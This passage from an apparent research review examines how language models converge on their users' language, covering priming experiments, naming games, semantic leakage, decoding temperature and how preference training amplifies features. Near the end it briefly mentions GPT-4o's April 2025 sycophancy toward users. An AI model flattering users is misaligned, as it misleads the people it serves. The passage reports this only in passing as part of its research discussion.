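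| Speaker | Adults: grammar | Adults: words | Adults: meaning | Children: grammar | Children: words | Children: meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.039 | 0.053 | 0.060 | 0.131 | 0.209 | 0.230 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.025 | 0.034 | 0.060 | 0.069 | 0.119 | 0.151 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 0.051 | 0.077 | 0.073 | 0.093 | 0.154 | 0.166 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 0.055 | 0.083 | 0.088 | 0.107 | 0.176 | 0.190 |

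Every model aligned more with children than with adults, as parents did, but the difference was smaller for the models. The measure of shared words was about four times as high with children as with adults for people, three and a half times as high for GPT-3.5 and twice as high for Llama 2.

The setup helped the models, because they were prompted to play a parent and the extract usually contained the real parent's earlier lines. Talk with a toddler also tends to stay on whatever is in the room, which raises the overlap between neighbouring lines for any speaker.

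Repeating more did not make the replies better. The Llama models sometimes copied the previous line or wrote "Uh-huh", and their replies to adults averaged below 3.5 out of 5 for quality, compared with 4.37 for GPT-3.5. In one extract, a child asked, "Where's Mommy's books?" and the mother answered, "They're in the hallway in a big bag." GPT-3.5 repeated more of the child's words than the mother did but didn't say where the books were: "Mommy will bring the books home this evening."

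### Adapting to what a partner can understand

Parents' speech is part of a wider pattern in which people reuse a partner's words more when they doubt that the partner would understand different ones. *A model of rational interlocutors* (Wu and Cai, 2026) reviews experiments by Branigan, Pearson, Cai and others in which a partner calls a picture by one of two acceptable names, such as "coach" instead of "bus", and the participant later names the same picture. Participants reused the name more often when they believed the partner was a child or a non-native speaker than when they believed it was an adult native speaker, even though every partner was a set of recordings. They also reused it more with a computer than with a person, and more with a "basic" computer than with an "advanced" one that behaved identically.

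Wu and Cai explain this as a trade-off between the effort of producing an utterance and the chance that the partner will understand it. A partner who has said "coach" must know the word, so repeating it is safe when the speaker is unsure what other words the partner knows. The pattern has exceptions. In typed dialogue, for instance, language learners aligned more with native speakers than with other learners.

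If this account is right, people no longer make a special effort to match a chatbot's language, because few users now think chatbots are poor at language. Wu and Cai cite Blevins's finding that ChatGPT's users match its language about as much as people match each other's, and a 2025 experiment in which speakers matched a partner's grammar less when they believed the partner was artificial.

A chatbot's behaviour may now matter more than people's beliefs about it. In *Human Alignment*, Cazalets, Janssens and colleagues (2025) had 20 people in Britain play a game in which two players each write a word at the same time, see both words and try again until they match, without reusing any earlier word. Participants played some games with people and some with GPT-4o, and the label on the partner was sometimes false. Games with GPT-4o took an average of 8.4 rounds, compared with 6.4 for games with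 people. The label made no significant difference.

Players also chose words less closely related to their partner's last word when the partner was GPT-4o. Cazalets and colleagues suggest that the model adapted to the players' words more than a person would, so players kept closer to their own words and let it adapt to them. Adapting fully is a poor strategy in this game if both sides do it, because each can end up near the other's previous word without matching. However, GPT-4o may simply have had different word associations from the players, and the sample was only 20 people.

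There is less evidence that models adjust to the kind of person they are talking to. Chang and Wang tested whether a user's word choices helped to predict the model's next turn, and compared users from different national cultures. The test was significant for 72 per cent of word categories with users from the most individualist countries, and 64 per cent with users from the most collectivist. The gap was wider for "indulgence", meaning the freedom to enjoy oneself, with 81 per cent for high-scoring countries and 52 per cent for low-scoring ones. The models' adaptation did not differ significantly according to how far a country accepts hierarchy.

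These gaps may reflect differences in how much data each group had. A statistical test detects more effects in a larger group, so the models and users in that group will both seem to adapt more. This pattern appeared with indulgence, where users' adaptation was 46 per cent in the high group and 19 per cent in the low one. Chang and Wang do not give the number of conversations in each group, and they did not compare the results with conversations between people.

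Nationality is also a poor guide to what someone can understand. A better test would be to give a model the bus-and-coach task and change only the description of its partner.

### Shorter names for shared things

Two people who keep referring to the same thing soon need fewer words for it. A patient might first ask a nurse for "the medicine for my back pain in a small blue medicine bottle" and, a week later, for "my back meds". Conceptual pacts, which are agreements between speakers about how to think of and refer to something, make this possible.

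In *Talk Less, Interact Better*, Hua and Artzi (2024) tested five models that can read images, including GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Claude 3 Opus. In each game, the model described one of four similar pictures so that a listener, played by GPT-4, could pick it out. Each picture came up six times. In 54 earlier games between people, the speakers' descriptions had grown shorter and settled on a few words.

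None of the models did this when they had only the rules of the game. GPT-4, Gemini and Claude wrote longer descriptions as the game went on and kept introducing new words. The two open models, IDEFICS and LLaVA, mostly repeated their first description.

Hua and Artzi then made the instructions more explicit. GPT-4 and Claude became briefer when asked to give no more information than the listener needed. Gemini also became briefer when asked for shorter and shorter messages, but all three models kept changing the words. They settled on stable short names only after the researchers also told them to reuse words from earlier messages and stick with the result.

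The models did better at understanding names that people had shortened. In a simplified version of the game, GPT-4 and Claude identified every picture correctly by the last round. They may have done this partly by linking messages to the pictures' labels, which never changed.

GPT-5 has not picked up the habit either, as Wang and colleagues' game with abstract shapes showed.

Extra training can teach models to shorten how they refer to things as a conversation goes on. Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025), in *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, searched 2,000 television scripts for cases where a character mentions something with a long phrase and someone later refers to it with a shorter one. They trained open models to prefer the long phrase for the first mention, when the listener could not yet know what the short one meant, and the short phrase for later mentions.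 In a word-guessing game outside the training, the models shortened their messages by up to 26 per cent.

The human baseline in that game is less representative than it looks, because Hua and colleagues excluded 35.5 per cent of their human players for repeatedly changing their wording. They reasoned that some of these players had misunderstood the instructions.

Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, trained a model without using examples of people shortening names. They had the 12-billion-parameter base version of Gemma 3 play the picture game with a copy of itself as the listener. The speaker produced four descriptions of each picture, and the researchers trained it to prefer the shortest one the listener understood.

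This training never rewarded a message for being shorter than the one in the previous round. Messages can still get shorter because the listener also sees the earlier rounds. At first, the listener might need "the man in the blue coat flying a kite" to identify the right photograph. Once the listener has seen that phrase paired with the picture, "blue coat" may be the shortest description that works.

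In games with human listeners, the trained model's messages about photographs shrank by 41 per cent over the game, while the listeners' success rose by about 15 per cent. The reward had to include both success and brevity. A model trained only for success wrote messages that grew 7 per cent longer, and one trained only for brevity was often too brief to be understood.

### Learning a norm without its purpose

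Hua and Artzi think that models fail to shorten names because producing words takes them no effort. A person gets tired of describing the same picture six times, and the listener gets tired of hearing it. A model learning to predict text also lacks the purposes behind the other norms, such as a lawyer's need to win the judge's vote or a parent's wish for the child to learn to talk. On this view, a model learns from text what people do but not why, so it picks up the habit without learning when it applies. The experiment by Vaduguru and colleagues is the best evidence for this, because a model began to shorten names once brevity and success both counted.

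The best reply is that the text already contains the conditions under which people adapt, and models have learned some of them. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 aligned more with toddlers than with adults, and a definition alone widened the smaller Llama's gap between ranks. GPT-4 shortened its descriptions when asked. Hua and colleagues taught a model the naming habit from scripts alone, without rewarding it for saving anyone effort. People's asymmetry between ranks may be partly an effect of turn length, so models that adapt almost equally to higher and lower status have not necessarily missed anything.

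This reply refutes the claim that models cannot learn a norm from text without the purpose behind it. It does not explain why models seldom shorten names unprompted, even though television scripts and many other dialogues show people doing it. Hua and colleagues had to select the relevant passages and train a model on them specifically, and that selection partly replaced the purpose that guides people.

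Sterken and Kirkpatrick's explanation, that training gives a model a single fixed manner, fits the evidence less well. They write that users cannot persuade a model to be sarcastic without breaking its safeguards, but Kandra and colleagues got GPT-4o and Llama 3 to play 17 characters with different styles by asking them to. These models can change their manner when told to, but often don't do so unasked.

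Later training may have suppressed models' tendency to shorten their descriptions. Vaduguru and colleagues cite evidence that RLHF makes replies longer, which works against short names. Researchers could test this by having a base model and its chatbot version play the same naming game. If only the base model shortens its descriptions, then it learned the norm in pretraining and later training overrode it.

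## Priming experiments: what pretraining and decoding contribute

Pretraining could also teach a model to copy its partner too much. Most articles, manuals and product pages have a single author, and someone who writes "can't" in the first paragraph will probably write it again in the third. A model therefore predicts such text better if it treats the earlier style as likely to continue. In a chat, the user wrote much of the earlier text, so a model that does the same in its own reply will write more like the user than another person would.

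This single-author hypothesis extends Blevins and colleagues' guess about pretraining. It explains why staying close to earlier text works well in most documents but badly in dialogue.

### Inferring the writer from the text

The hypothesis treats prediction as inference about who is writing. Suppose there are two styles, equally common. Casual writers choose "can't" over "cannot" 90 per cent of the time, and formal writers 20 per cent. With no text to go on, the probability of "can't" is 55 per cent. After three uses of "can't" and none of "cannot", the probability that the writer is casual is

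0.9³ / (0.9³ + 0.2³) = 0.989

The same writer's next choice will then be "can't" with a probability of 0.989 × 0.9 + 0.011 × 0.2, or 89 per cent.

Now suppose the three uses came in a message that somebody else is answering. If people share their partner's style 60 per cent of the time, the person replying will choose "can't" 62 per cent of the time. People in this example converge by 7 percentage points, from 55 to 62, while a model that treats the whole chat as one person's writing converges by 34 points.

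Real models make this mistake at most partially, since they kept the two speakers apart in the borrowed human dialogues. But those dialogues included earlier turns in the model's own role for it to follow, and a new chat has none. The hypothesis therefore predicts that convergence will be strongest in a model's first reply. GPT-4o's replies in WildChat fit this prediction, though the content of users' opening messages may also explain the pattern.

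### Priming within a text

The first half of the hypothesis, that models expect a style to continue, has good support from experiments on structural priming, meaning the priming of sentence structures. Sinclair, Jumelet and colleagues (2021), in *Structural Persistence in Language Models*, built about 1.3 million pairs of sentences to test it. For example, they preceded "The professor sent the tea to the band" with either "A pilot bought a pie for an attorney" or "A pilot bought an attorney a pie". Neither opening sentence, or prime, shares a word with the target sentence, but the first has the same structure. They defined the effect as

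log P(target | prime with the same structure) − log P(target | prime with the other structure)

A positive result means the matching prime made the target more probable. If structure made no difference, this would happen for about 50 per cent of targets. In the large version of GPT-2, from 2019, it happened for 65 per cent of targets like "sent the tea to the band", 72 per cent of targets like "sent the band the tea", 81 per cent of passive sentences and 61 per cent of active ones.

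The priming effect weakened when other sentences came between prime and target, and grew steadily as the number of matching primes rose from one to five. Two older models trained on sentences in shuffled order showed no notable priming, which fits the idea that priming comes from training on consecutive sentences in real documents. However, the older models also had a different architecture, so sentence order may not explain the whole difference.

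Jumelet, Zuidema and Sinclair (2024), in *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?*, ran similar tests on larger models, including Llama 2 and Mistral, both from 2023. The newer models' priming was more lopsided than GPT-2's. A matching prime helped both versions of a target in only 26 to 38 per cent of cases. The priming became stronger and more balanced when prime and target shared words, even words such as "the" and "to". In people, structural priming does not depend on repeating such words.

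This difference could affect convergence scores, because language style matching and the coordination score count exactly these words. If a repeated "the" or "to" influences a model more than it does a person, the model could score higher than people on both measures without responding more strongly to sentence structure. But neither study tested people on the same sentences. Pucci, Li and Sinclair (2026), in *Patterns of Priming in Production*, cite a 2026 comparison in which models predicted human priming less well when prime and target shared function words. They suggest that repeated words may affect models more than people.

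### Why rarer structures prime more strongly

In both people and models, an unexpected prime has a larger effect than an expected one. Eberstadt found a related pattern in the DailyDialog replies. Models reused more grammatical rules from the turn they were answering than from an unrelated turn, and the difference was larger for rarer rules.

One psychological theory of priming holds that a recent structure stays active for a while. Another holds that people adjust their expectations after each error in prediction. *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (2026) explains that the error theory predicts a stronger effect from unexpected primes, while the activation theory in its standard form does not. Zhou, Frank and McCoy (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning a Type of Error-Driven Learning?*, therefore used this stronger effect to test whether models learn from error when they adapt to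 the text in their context without any change to the network.

But inference about the writer produces the same pattern. Suppose each writer has a fixed rate of using a form and makes each choice independently. After one use of the form, the probability that the same writer will use it again rises by

variance of the rate across writers / average rate

In the two-style example, the rates are 0.9 and 0.2 for "can't" and 0.1 and 0.8 for "cannot", so both forms have a variance of 0.1225. One "can't" raises the probability of another by 22 points, from 55 to 77 per cent, while one "cannot" raises the probability of another by 27 points, from 45 to 72 per cent. The rarer form has the larger effect because it is stronger evidence of the writer's style, so a larger effect for rarer forms does not by itself show that a model is correcting errors.

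### Priming when models write

Sinclair, Jumelet and their colleagues measured the probabilities of sentences they had written. Cai, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?*, had models write the sentences, using early 2023 versions of ChatGPT and the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna. Each model first completed an opening such as "The racing driver gave the torn overall ...", which invites "to his mechanic", or "The racing driver gave the helpful mechanic ...", which invites "a wrench". It then completed "The patient showed ...", which could become "his hand to the nurse" or "the nurse his hand".

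ChatGPT used the "to" structure in 71 per cent of its second sentences after using it in the first, and in 58 per cent after using the other structure. For Vicuna, the figures were 81 and 51 per cent. The effect was stronger in both models when the two sentences had the same verb. However, each model completed both sentences itself, so it was mostly repeating its own grammar rather than a partner's.

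Another of their tests measured whether the models adapted their vocabulary to the user's country. A simulated user claimed to be from either Britain or the United States, then gave definitions of things with different names in the two countries, such as "flat" and "apartment". ChatGPT answered with the American word 93 per cent of the time for the American user and 91 per cent for the British user. Vicuna did so 88 and 65 per cent of the time. ChatGPT therefore barely adapted its vocabulary to the user, though it showed clear structural priming. The reason for the gap between the models is unclear, because they differ in size and training, and ChatGPT answered many questions in each session while Vicuna answered one.

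Pucci and colleagues ran the most recent of these experiments on seven base models from the Phi, Gemma, EuroLLM and Qwen families. They gave each model a sentence followed by an unfinished one, such as "The student sent the ...", and sampled a continuation. They counted how often the model used a preposition, as in "gave a toy to a man", or two objects, as in "gave a man a toy". The table shows the range across the seven models when the two sentences had unrelated content.

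| Text before the unfinished sentence | Completions with a preposition (%) | Completions with two objects (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2–10.5 | 1.3–3.7 |
| A sentence with neither structure | 7.5–9.7 | 2.2–3.6 |
| A sentence with the other structure | 18.0–21.6 | 3.9–5.4 |
| A sentence with the same structure | 24.2–30.8 | 6.9–11.6 |

Every model used each structure most often after a sentence that had it. But compared with a sentence that had neither structure, a sentence with two objects also roughly doubled the number of completions with a preposition. On average, this increase was about 60 per cent as large as the one after a sentence with a preposition. Much of the apparent priming may therefore come from the earlier sentence describing someone giving something to someone else, whatever its grammar. A shared kind of event can inflate structural matching, just as a shared topic inflates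 the scores for nouns in ChatGPT logs.

The priming effect was stronger when the unfinished sentence began with the person mentioned last, as in "The princess gave the man a book. The man gave ...". The models used two objects in 17 to 28 per cent of these completions. Completions that repeated the structure also repeated more of the prime's words.

The percentages depend on the accuracy of a program that labelled the completions. It agreed with human labels 86 to 90 per cent of the time overall, but only half of the EuroLLM completions it labelled as having a preposition structure had one. In a smaller set the researchers labelled by hand, unrelated primes usually had effects in the same direction, but most were not statistically significant. The researchers plan to collect human completions for the same sentences, which would show whether the models repeat structures more often than people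 do.

### Copied words and leaking themes

Copying exact words requires a simpler mechanism. Models have components called attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions in a text to the current one. Some of these form circuits known as induction heads. Suppose "Dr Okafor" appears early in a document and "Dr" appears again later. One head has stored at the position of "Okafor" that the previous word was "Dr". When the second "Dr" appears, another head finds that position and raises the probability of "Okafor".

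Researchers at Anthropic described induction heads in 2021. In 2022 they reported that these circuits form in a short period early in training, when models also become much better at using earlier text to predict what comes next. The evidence that induction heads cause this improvement is strongest in small models.

Induction heads help explain how a model can repeat a name it never saw in training. They need no information about who wrote the earlier text, so they can copy from a user as easily as from the model's own turns. But a model with induction heads doesn't necessarily copy too much, because documents do repeat names, and other parts of the network can strengthen or suppress the copying. Copying words also can't explain priming between sentences that share no words.

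The meaning of a word can also influence what a model writes later. *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* (Gonen, Blevins and colleagues, 2024) calls this semantic leakage. Given the words "He likes yellow. He works as a", GPT-4o answered "school bus driver". The researchers wrote 109 such prompts and compared the answer to each with the answer to a version without the key word, in this case "yellow". The leak rate is the percentage of cases in which the answer to the full prompt is closer in meaning to the key word than the other answer is. Without leakage, it should be 50 per cent.

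All 13 models, from the GPT and Llama families, leaked. GPT-4o's rate was between 70 and 85 per cent, depending on which program judged the similarity. For the largest instruction-tuned Llama 3, the rate averaged 67 per cent according to two human judges and was 71 to 77 per cent according to the programs. Instruction-tuned Llama models leaked more than their base versions, so training after pretraining may strengthen the tendency.

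Leakage is weaker evidence than it appears that earlier words influence models more than people, because Gonen and colleagues did not ask people to complete the prompts. Neighbouring sentences in real texts are usually connected, so someone asked to continue "He likes koalas. His favorite food is" might also assume that the koalas were mentioned for a reason and write "eucalyptus leaves" as a joke.

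Words in the prompt still influence what later models write. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman (2026) gave five leading models a secret word to keep out of their writing. None of them used the word, but their choice of topic, imagery and setting revealed it up to 79 per cent of the time. When told to hide the word actively, the models steered so far away from it that the avoidance was detectable too. Short jokes did not reveal the word, because the models tended to tell the same few jokes whatever the secret was. A word in the prompt can therefore influence a model's long replies without affecting its stock ones.

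### The perfect-predictor objection

None of this explains why a model should copy more than people do. If a base model had learned the exact probability of each next word in human dialogue and was sampled at a temperature of 1, its replies would have the same distribution as people's replies to the same turns. It would use "can't", repeat names and reuse grammar as often as people do, so its average score on any measure of convergence would equal the human baseline.

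Pretraining pushes a model towards those probabilities. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next word. In the two-style example, people replying to the message use "can't" 62 per cent of the time. A model that gives it a probability of 89 per cent has an average error of 0.92, compared with 0.66 for a model that gives the correct probability. Training should therefore reduce excessive copying, provided the model sees enough dialogue and can detect when the speaker changes.

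Real models may fall short of this ideal. A small model may lack the capacity to learn how each speaker's style relates to the other's, and instead learn a cruder rule that recent words are likely to recur. If dialogue makes up little of the training text, predicting it better will reduce the overall error only slightly, so a model may learn those patterns late or poorly.

An unfamiliar format can cause excess imitation even in a model that predicts its training documents perfectly. Suppose a chat has speaker labels that rarely appeared in training, and 95 per cent of the training documents that looked similar had one author. If the rate of "can't" is 89 per cent in those documents and 62 per cent in the ones with more than one author, the best prediction across both groups is 0.95 × 89 + 0.05 × 62, or about 88 per cent. That is correct on average for the documents but far too high for the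 chat, which has more than one author.

Researchers could test whether a base model keeps two speakers' styles apart by giving it the same two turns with different labels, one version attributing both turns to the same person and the other to different people. If the model's expectations about style hardly changed, it would be treating the partner's style as the speaker's own. The priming experiments with unlabelled sentences cannot test this, because nothing in them marks a change of speaker.

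The perfect-predictor argument applies to base models. Once developers train a model to give preferred answers, the goal is no longer to match human dialogue, so even perfect training could leave the model resembling its users either more or less than a person would.

### What a low temperature does to copying

Decoding can create an excess even in a perfect predictor, as the example of "hiya" and "hello" showed. At Blevins and colleagues' temperature of 0.4, the exponent 1/T is 2.5. If there are only two possible words and the repeated one has a probability of 0.6, it rises to

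0.6^2.5 / (0.6^2.5 + 0.4^2.5) = 0.73

If the repeated word starts at 0.2, it falls to 0.03. A low temperature amplifies copying that was already likely and suppresses the rest.

"Likely" here means more likely than each alternative, even if the probability is below one half. Suppose the repeated word has a probability of 0.2 and competes with eight words at 0.1 each. Sampling at a temperature of 0.4 raises its probability to 0.41. A name that the partner has just mentioned may gain in the same way, since it often competes with many names that are each improbable.

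Convergence also depends on how often a speaker uses a feature when the partner has not. The next table shows how much more often a perfect predictor would use a feature after a turn that contains it than after one that does not, assuming the model makes one yes-or-no choice per reply.

| People's rate after a turn with the feature, and without it | Gap at temperature 1 | At 0.7 | At 0.4 | At 0 |
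|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| 80% and 60% | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| 20% and 10% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

At a temperature of 0, the system always picks the more likely option. It copies its partner every time in the first row, always uses the feature in the second, and never uses it in the third. The same setting can therefore cause over-convergence on one feature and remove convergence on another.

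This leaves it unclear why the base models imitated more than people did in DailyDialog. Eberstadt compared the models' grammar with people's using replies from the same runs, at a temperature of 0.4, so the comparison cannot separate what the models learned from the effect of temperature.

### Loops and repetition penalties

Repeating a phrase can also make a model more likely to repeat it again, because each repeat adds evidence to the text that the phrase will return. Sinclair and colleagues compared a sentence's probability after an exact copy of itself with its probability after a sentence with the same content but the alternative structure. By their measure, an active sentence was about 12 times as probable after the copy, and a sentence with two objects was about 24,000 times as probable.

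A model that always picks the most likely word stays in a loop until another word becomes more likely. Sampling at a temperature of 1 gives it a chance to escape at every step. If each repetition has a 90 per cent chance of leading to another, only 35 per cent of loops will last for ten more repetitions. Loops like the endless goodbyes in Kandra and colleagues' conversations may therefore result from both a learned tendency to repeat and a decoding rule that reinforces it.

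Developers can discourage loops with a repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of words that have already appeared. If the program subtracts 0.5 from a word's logit, the word's odds fall by 39 per cent, and a probability of 0.6 becomes 0.48. Some programs penalise every earlier word, including the user's, which directly reduces convergence. Others penalise only words already in the reply, so the model can still use a user's word once without a penalty.

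Either version of the penalty can distort measurements of style. People cannot avoid repeating "the" and "of", so penalizing these words may push a long reply towards unusual grammar. A penalty can also make a model replace a name with a description, which lowers the count of shared names without reducing the partner's influence on the model.

### Separating learning from decoding

No published experiment appears to have varied temperature and measured convergence directly. Gonen and colleagues' study comes closest, testing leakage at temperatures of 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5. Most Llama models leaked more at lower temperatures, with the most leakage at 0. The GPT models showed no clear trend, and GPT-4o leaked most at 1, so a low temperature cannot be the only cause of leakage. Gonen and colleagues add that OpenAI's temperature setting may not work exactly as expected, since the models gave different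 answers to the same prompt even at 0.

Temperature can change how a model behaves in conversation. *F-Actor* (2026) tested a spoken-dialogue model at temperatures from 0.6 to 1.0. At higher temperatures, the speakers interrupted each other more, gave short signals of attention more often and shared the speaking time more evenly. The experiment did not measure whether their language became more similar.

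Researchers could run the missing test on the human dialogues that Blevins and colleagues used. Each base model would reply to the same turns at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1, with no repetition penalty and no cut-off that removes unlikely words. The replies would need to be of similar length, and each temperature would need its own shuffled baseline because temperature also changes how often a model uses each word. If the excess imitation disappeared at temperature 1, decoding would be the likely cause; if it remained, that would point to what the model had learned.

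Without generating any replies, researchers could also record the probability that the model gives to a repetition at each point in a human dialogue where the next word might repeat one of the partner's. If that probability averaged 30 per cent but people repeated a word only 20 per cent of the time, the model would have learned to overestimate repetition. Running the same check on the instruction-tuned version would show how much later training had changed those probabilities.

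## Features that training after pretraining exaggerates

Training after pretraining changes language models' probabilities, which leads them to use some words and constructions far more often than people do. These are exaggerated distributional features. Any single use may be good English, so the excess shows only in counts across many texts. If raters tend to prefer replies that resemble the user's message, training could exaggerate resemblance too.

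### Grammar and vocabulary after tuning

*Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart, Markey and colleagues, 2024) counted 66 grammatical and stylistic features in texts by people and models. The researchers took two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each of 12,000 English texts, which included academic articles, news, fiction, blogs, scripts and transcribed speech. They gave each model the first passage, asked it to write 500 more words in the same style, tone and diction, and compared the result with the author's real second passage. They tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini, both from 2024, and the base and instruction-tuned versions of two Llama 3 models.

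GPT-4o used present participial clauses 5.3 times as often as people did. One of its sentences has two: "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows." It used nominalizations, which are nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development", 2.1 times as often as people did. It used passives that don't say who did the action about half as often. The instruction-tuned Llama models also overused participial clauses and nominalizations, while the base versions were much closer to human rates. Larger models were no closer to people than smaller ones.

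Vocabulary followed the same pattern. GPT-4o used "tapestry" 155 times as often as people did, and 23 per cent of its texts contained the word. The base models also overused some odd words, but mostly by chance. The smaller base Llama used "Deborah" 52 times as often as people did, largely because one text repeated the name 308 times.

All six models received 500 words in the target style and an instruction to continue the text, but the tuned models still reverted to their own style. Some of the difference may arise because pretraining prepares base models to continue documents, so the task suits them. Reinhart and colleagues attribute the rest to instruction tuning, but tuned models have usually gone through several kinds of training, and developers do not document these well enough for outsiders to tell which one is responsible.

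In *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026) replaced the sample passage with a description of the situation, such as who was talking and about what. Seven instruction-tuned open models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Apertus families had to work out the appropriate style themselves. They wrote everyday conversation, introductions to research papers, how-to articles, stories and news.

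The researchers turned each text into a list of 67 feature rates. To compare a whole collection of model texts with a collection of human ones, they used a measure called maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD² = average similarity within the human texts + average similarity within the model's texts − 2 × average similarity between the two collections

The score is near zero when the two collections have the same mixture of features, and it rises when texts resemble others in their own collection more than those in the other collection. Two random samples of 600 human texts almost always scored below about 0.0025, and every model scored above that in all five kinds of writing. Qwen models came closest to people in conversation, stories and news, and Apertus came closest in research papers and how-to articles.

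Conversation was among the hardest kinds of text for the models to imitate. All seven models made it less involved and more informational than human conversation, and a simple classifier could tell the two apart with 98.8 per cent accuracy. Showing a model up to three human examples usually helped only a little.

With few exceptions, the models again overused participial clauses and nominalizations. Their text was sampled at a temperature of 1 with no cut-off for unlikely words, so low-temperature decoding cannot be the cause. Nieth and colleagues suspect instruction tuning, noting that Apertus, tuned on about 4 million examples, was closer to people than Llama 3.3, tuned on more than 10 million, in every kind of writing except conversation. But the two models also differ in their pretraining, and the study included no base models. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) traces models' heavy use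 of "not X but Y" mainly to RLHF, but acknowledges that it likewise compares people only with tuned models.

These habits also vary with the genre and the model. *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (2025) examined news written in the style of the *New York Times* and found 1,736 participial clauses in the human-written text and an average of 1,116 in the models' text.

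### Do raters like the overused words?

The best-known word that language models overuse is "delve". Chen and colleagues cite a study of biomedical abstracts in which words typical of language models, such as "delves", appeared up to 28 times as often as expected. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) tested whether human feedback causes this overuse.

They first gave the base and instruction-tuned versions of the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 (2024) the opening halves of 9,853 medical abstracts published in 2020, and had each version write the rest. The tuned version used "underscore" 125 times per million words, compared with 4 for the base version. For "nuanced" the figures were 51 and 0.6. The base figure for "nuanced" amounts to only one or two uses in the whole collection, so the increase of more than 8,000 per cent means little. The number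 of words affected is more telling. The tuned model used 814 words significantly more than the base model did, and it used 813 of those more than the human authors did.

One of those words was "radar". Some of the abstracts were about radar, and the tuned model used the word in its continuations while the base model did not. Juzek and Ward rightly treat this as noise in a study of favourite words, but it is relevant to convergence as a small sign that tuning can make a model repeat words from its prompt more often.

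Next they asked people to choose between abstracts in 30 pairs. The tuned Llama generated both abstracts in each pair. They covered the same content at about the same length, but one had many more of the overused words. The researchers recruited 400 people in countries such as Kenya, Nigeria and the Philippines, because AI companies often hire raters in the Global South. They excluded nearly half of the participants, mostly for failing attention checks, which left 4,039 choices. Participants chose the abstract with more overused words 52.4 per cent of the time.

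This support is weaker than it seems. The researchers' main test treats all 4,039 choices as independent, although each person made up to 20 of them. They also ran a regression that allows for differences between people and between abstracts, but its reported significant result shows only that the share differs from zero. The printed figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so 52.4% is only 1.5 standard errors above an even split, which is not significant at the usual 5% level.

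Another problem is that participants chose the abstract with more overused words only 46.6 per cent of the time when it contained "nuanced", the word with the largest increase, compared with 54.5 per cent for the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suggest that "nuanced" may have stood out to participants, as "delve" does to many readers now. People who rated replies before these words became notorious may have felt differently, but researchers can no longer test this.

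### How a preference becomes a habit

A weak preference can still have a large effect, because preference training changes the model in proportion to an exponential of the reward. Let p(y|x) be the probability that the starting model gives reply y to message x, and let r be the reward for that reply. Developers usually penalise the model for drifting from its starting probabilities, with a strength β. The model that best balances reward against penalty gives each reply a probability proportional to

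p(y|x) · exp(r/β)

To see what this does to a single feature, suppose a share q of the starting model's replies has it, and these replies earn Δ more reward than the rest. If training moves the share to s, the gain is sΔ and the smallest possible penalty is

β × [s ln(s/q) + (1 − s) ln((1 − s)/(1 − q))]

Setting the slope of the gain equal to the slope of the penalty gives

s/(1 − s) = q/(1 − q) × exp(Δ/β)

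Training multiplies the odds of the feature by exp(Δ/β). If 20 per cent of replies have the feature before training, its odds are 0.25. With a reward advantage Δ of 1 and a β of 0.5, training multiplies those odds by e², or about 7.4, which raises them to 1.85. The feature then appears in 65 per cent of replies.

An advantage of 1 is a strong preference. Under the usual model of ratings, people choose the better-rewarded reply with probability 1/(1 + exp(−Δ)), which is 73 per cent when Δ is 1. But only the ratio of Δ to β matters, so a weaker preference can have the same effect. If raters choose replies with the feature in 55 comparisons out of 100, Δ is 0.2, and a β of 0.1 again raises the feature from 20 to 65 per cent. A low sampling temperature could not produce this effect, because in a simple choice between two options it makes the rarer one even rarer.

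By this arithmetic, the 52.4 per cent preference in Juzek and Ward's test would raise a feature's frequency from 20 to about 40 per cent at a β of 0.1. Rater preference cannot explain "nuanced", because their raters tended to choose against the word, which should have made it rarer.

The formula applies to preference training, whether it uses a separate reward model or, as in direct preference optimization (DPO), trains on pairs of replies without one. A model can also pick up an overused word during instruction tuning, with no rater involved, for instance because an earlier chatbot wrote the example answers.

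### Is matching the user such a feature?

Unlike a liking for "tapestry", a preference for matching favours different replies depending on what the user wrote. Suppose a starting model uses contractions in 60 per cent of replies to casual messages and 30 per cent of replies to formal ones. The table shows what the formula predicts for three kinds of rater, with an advantage of 1 and a β of 0.5.

| Raters favour | Contractions after casual messages (%) | Contractions after formal messages (%) | Gap |
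|---|---|---|---|
| (Starting model) | 60.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| Replies without contractions | 16.9 | 5.5 | 11.4 |
| Replies with contractions | 91.7 | 76.0 | 15.7 |
| Replies that match the user | 91.7 | 5.5 | 86.2 |

A fixed preference for or against a feature pushes the model's rate of using it towards an extreme, both when its partner has used the feature and when the partner hasn't, so the gap between the two rates shrinks. The gap widens only when the preference is for matching the partner.

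There is little evidence that raters prefer replies that match the user's style. Eberstadt raises the possibility, citing research in which people judged others more favourably when they saw them as similar to themselves, but does not test whether this applies to replies. Even if it does, paid raters often judge replies to messages that somebody else wrote, so they would favour their own style, which may not be the user's. The effect is more likely to reward matching when users rate replies to their own messages. Such ratings may have contributed to GPT-4o's sycophancy in April 2025, but flattering users is different from matching their style.

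*PersonaFactory* (Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) provides some indirect evidence. It had the language model MiniMax-M2.5 judge which of two replies suited a user better. The model chose replies in a style picked for that user over replies in a random style 60 per cent of the time. However, MiniMax-M2.5 had also picked the styles, so the result partly reflects the model's consistency with itself. The styles were ways of presenting an answer, such as compact expert prose or numbered steps, not copies of how the user wrote.

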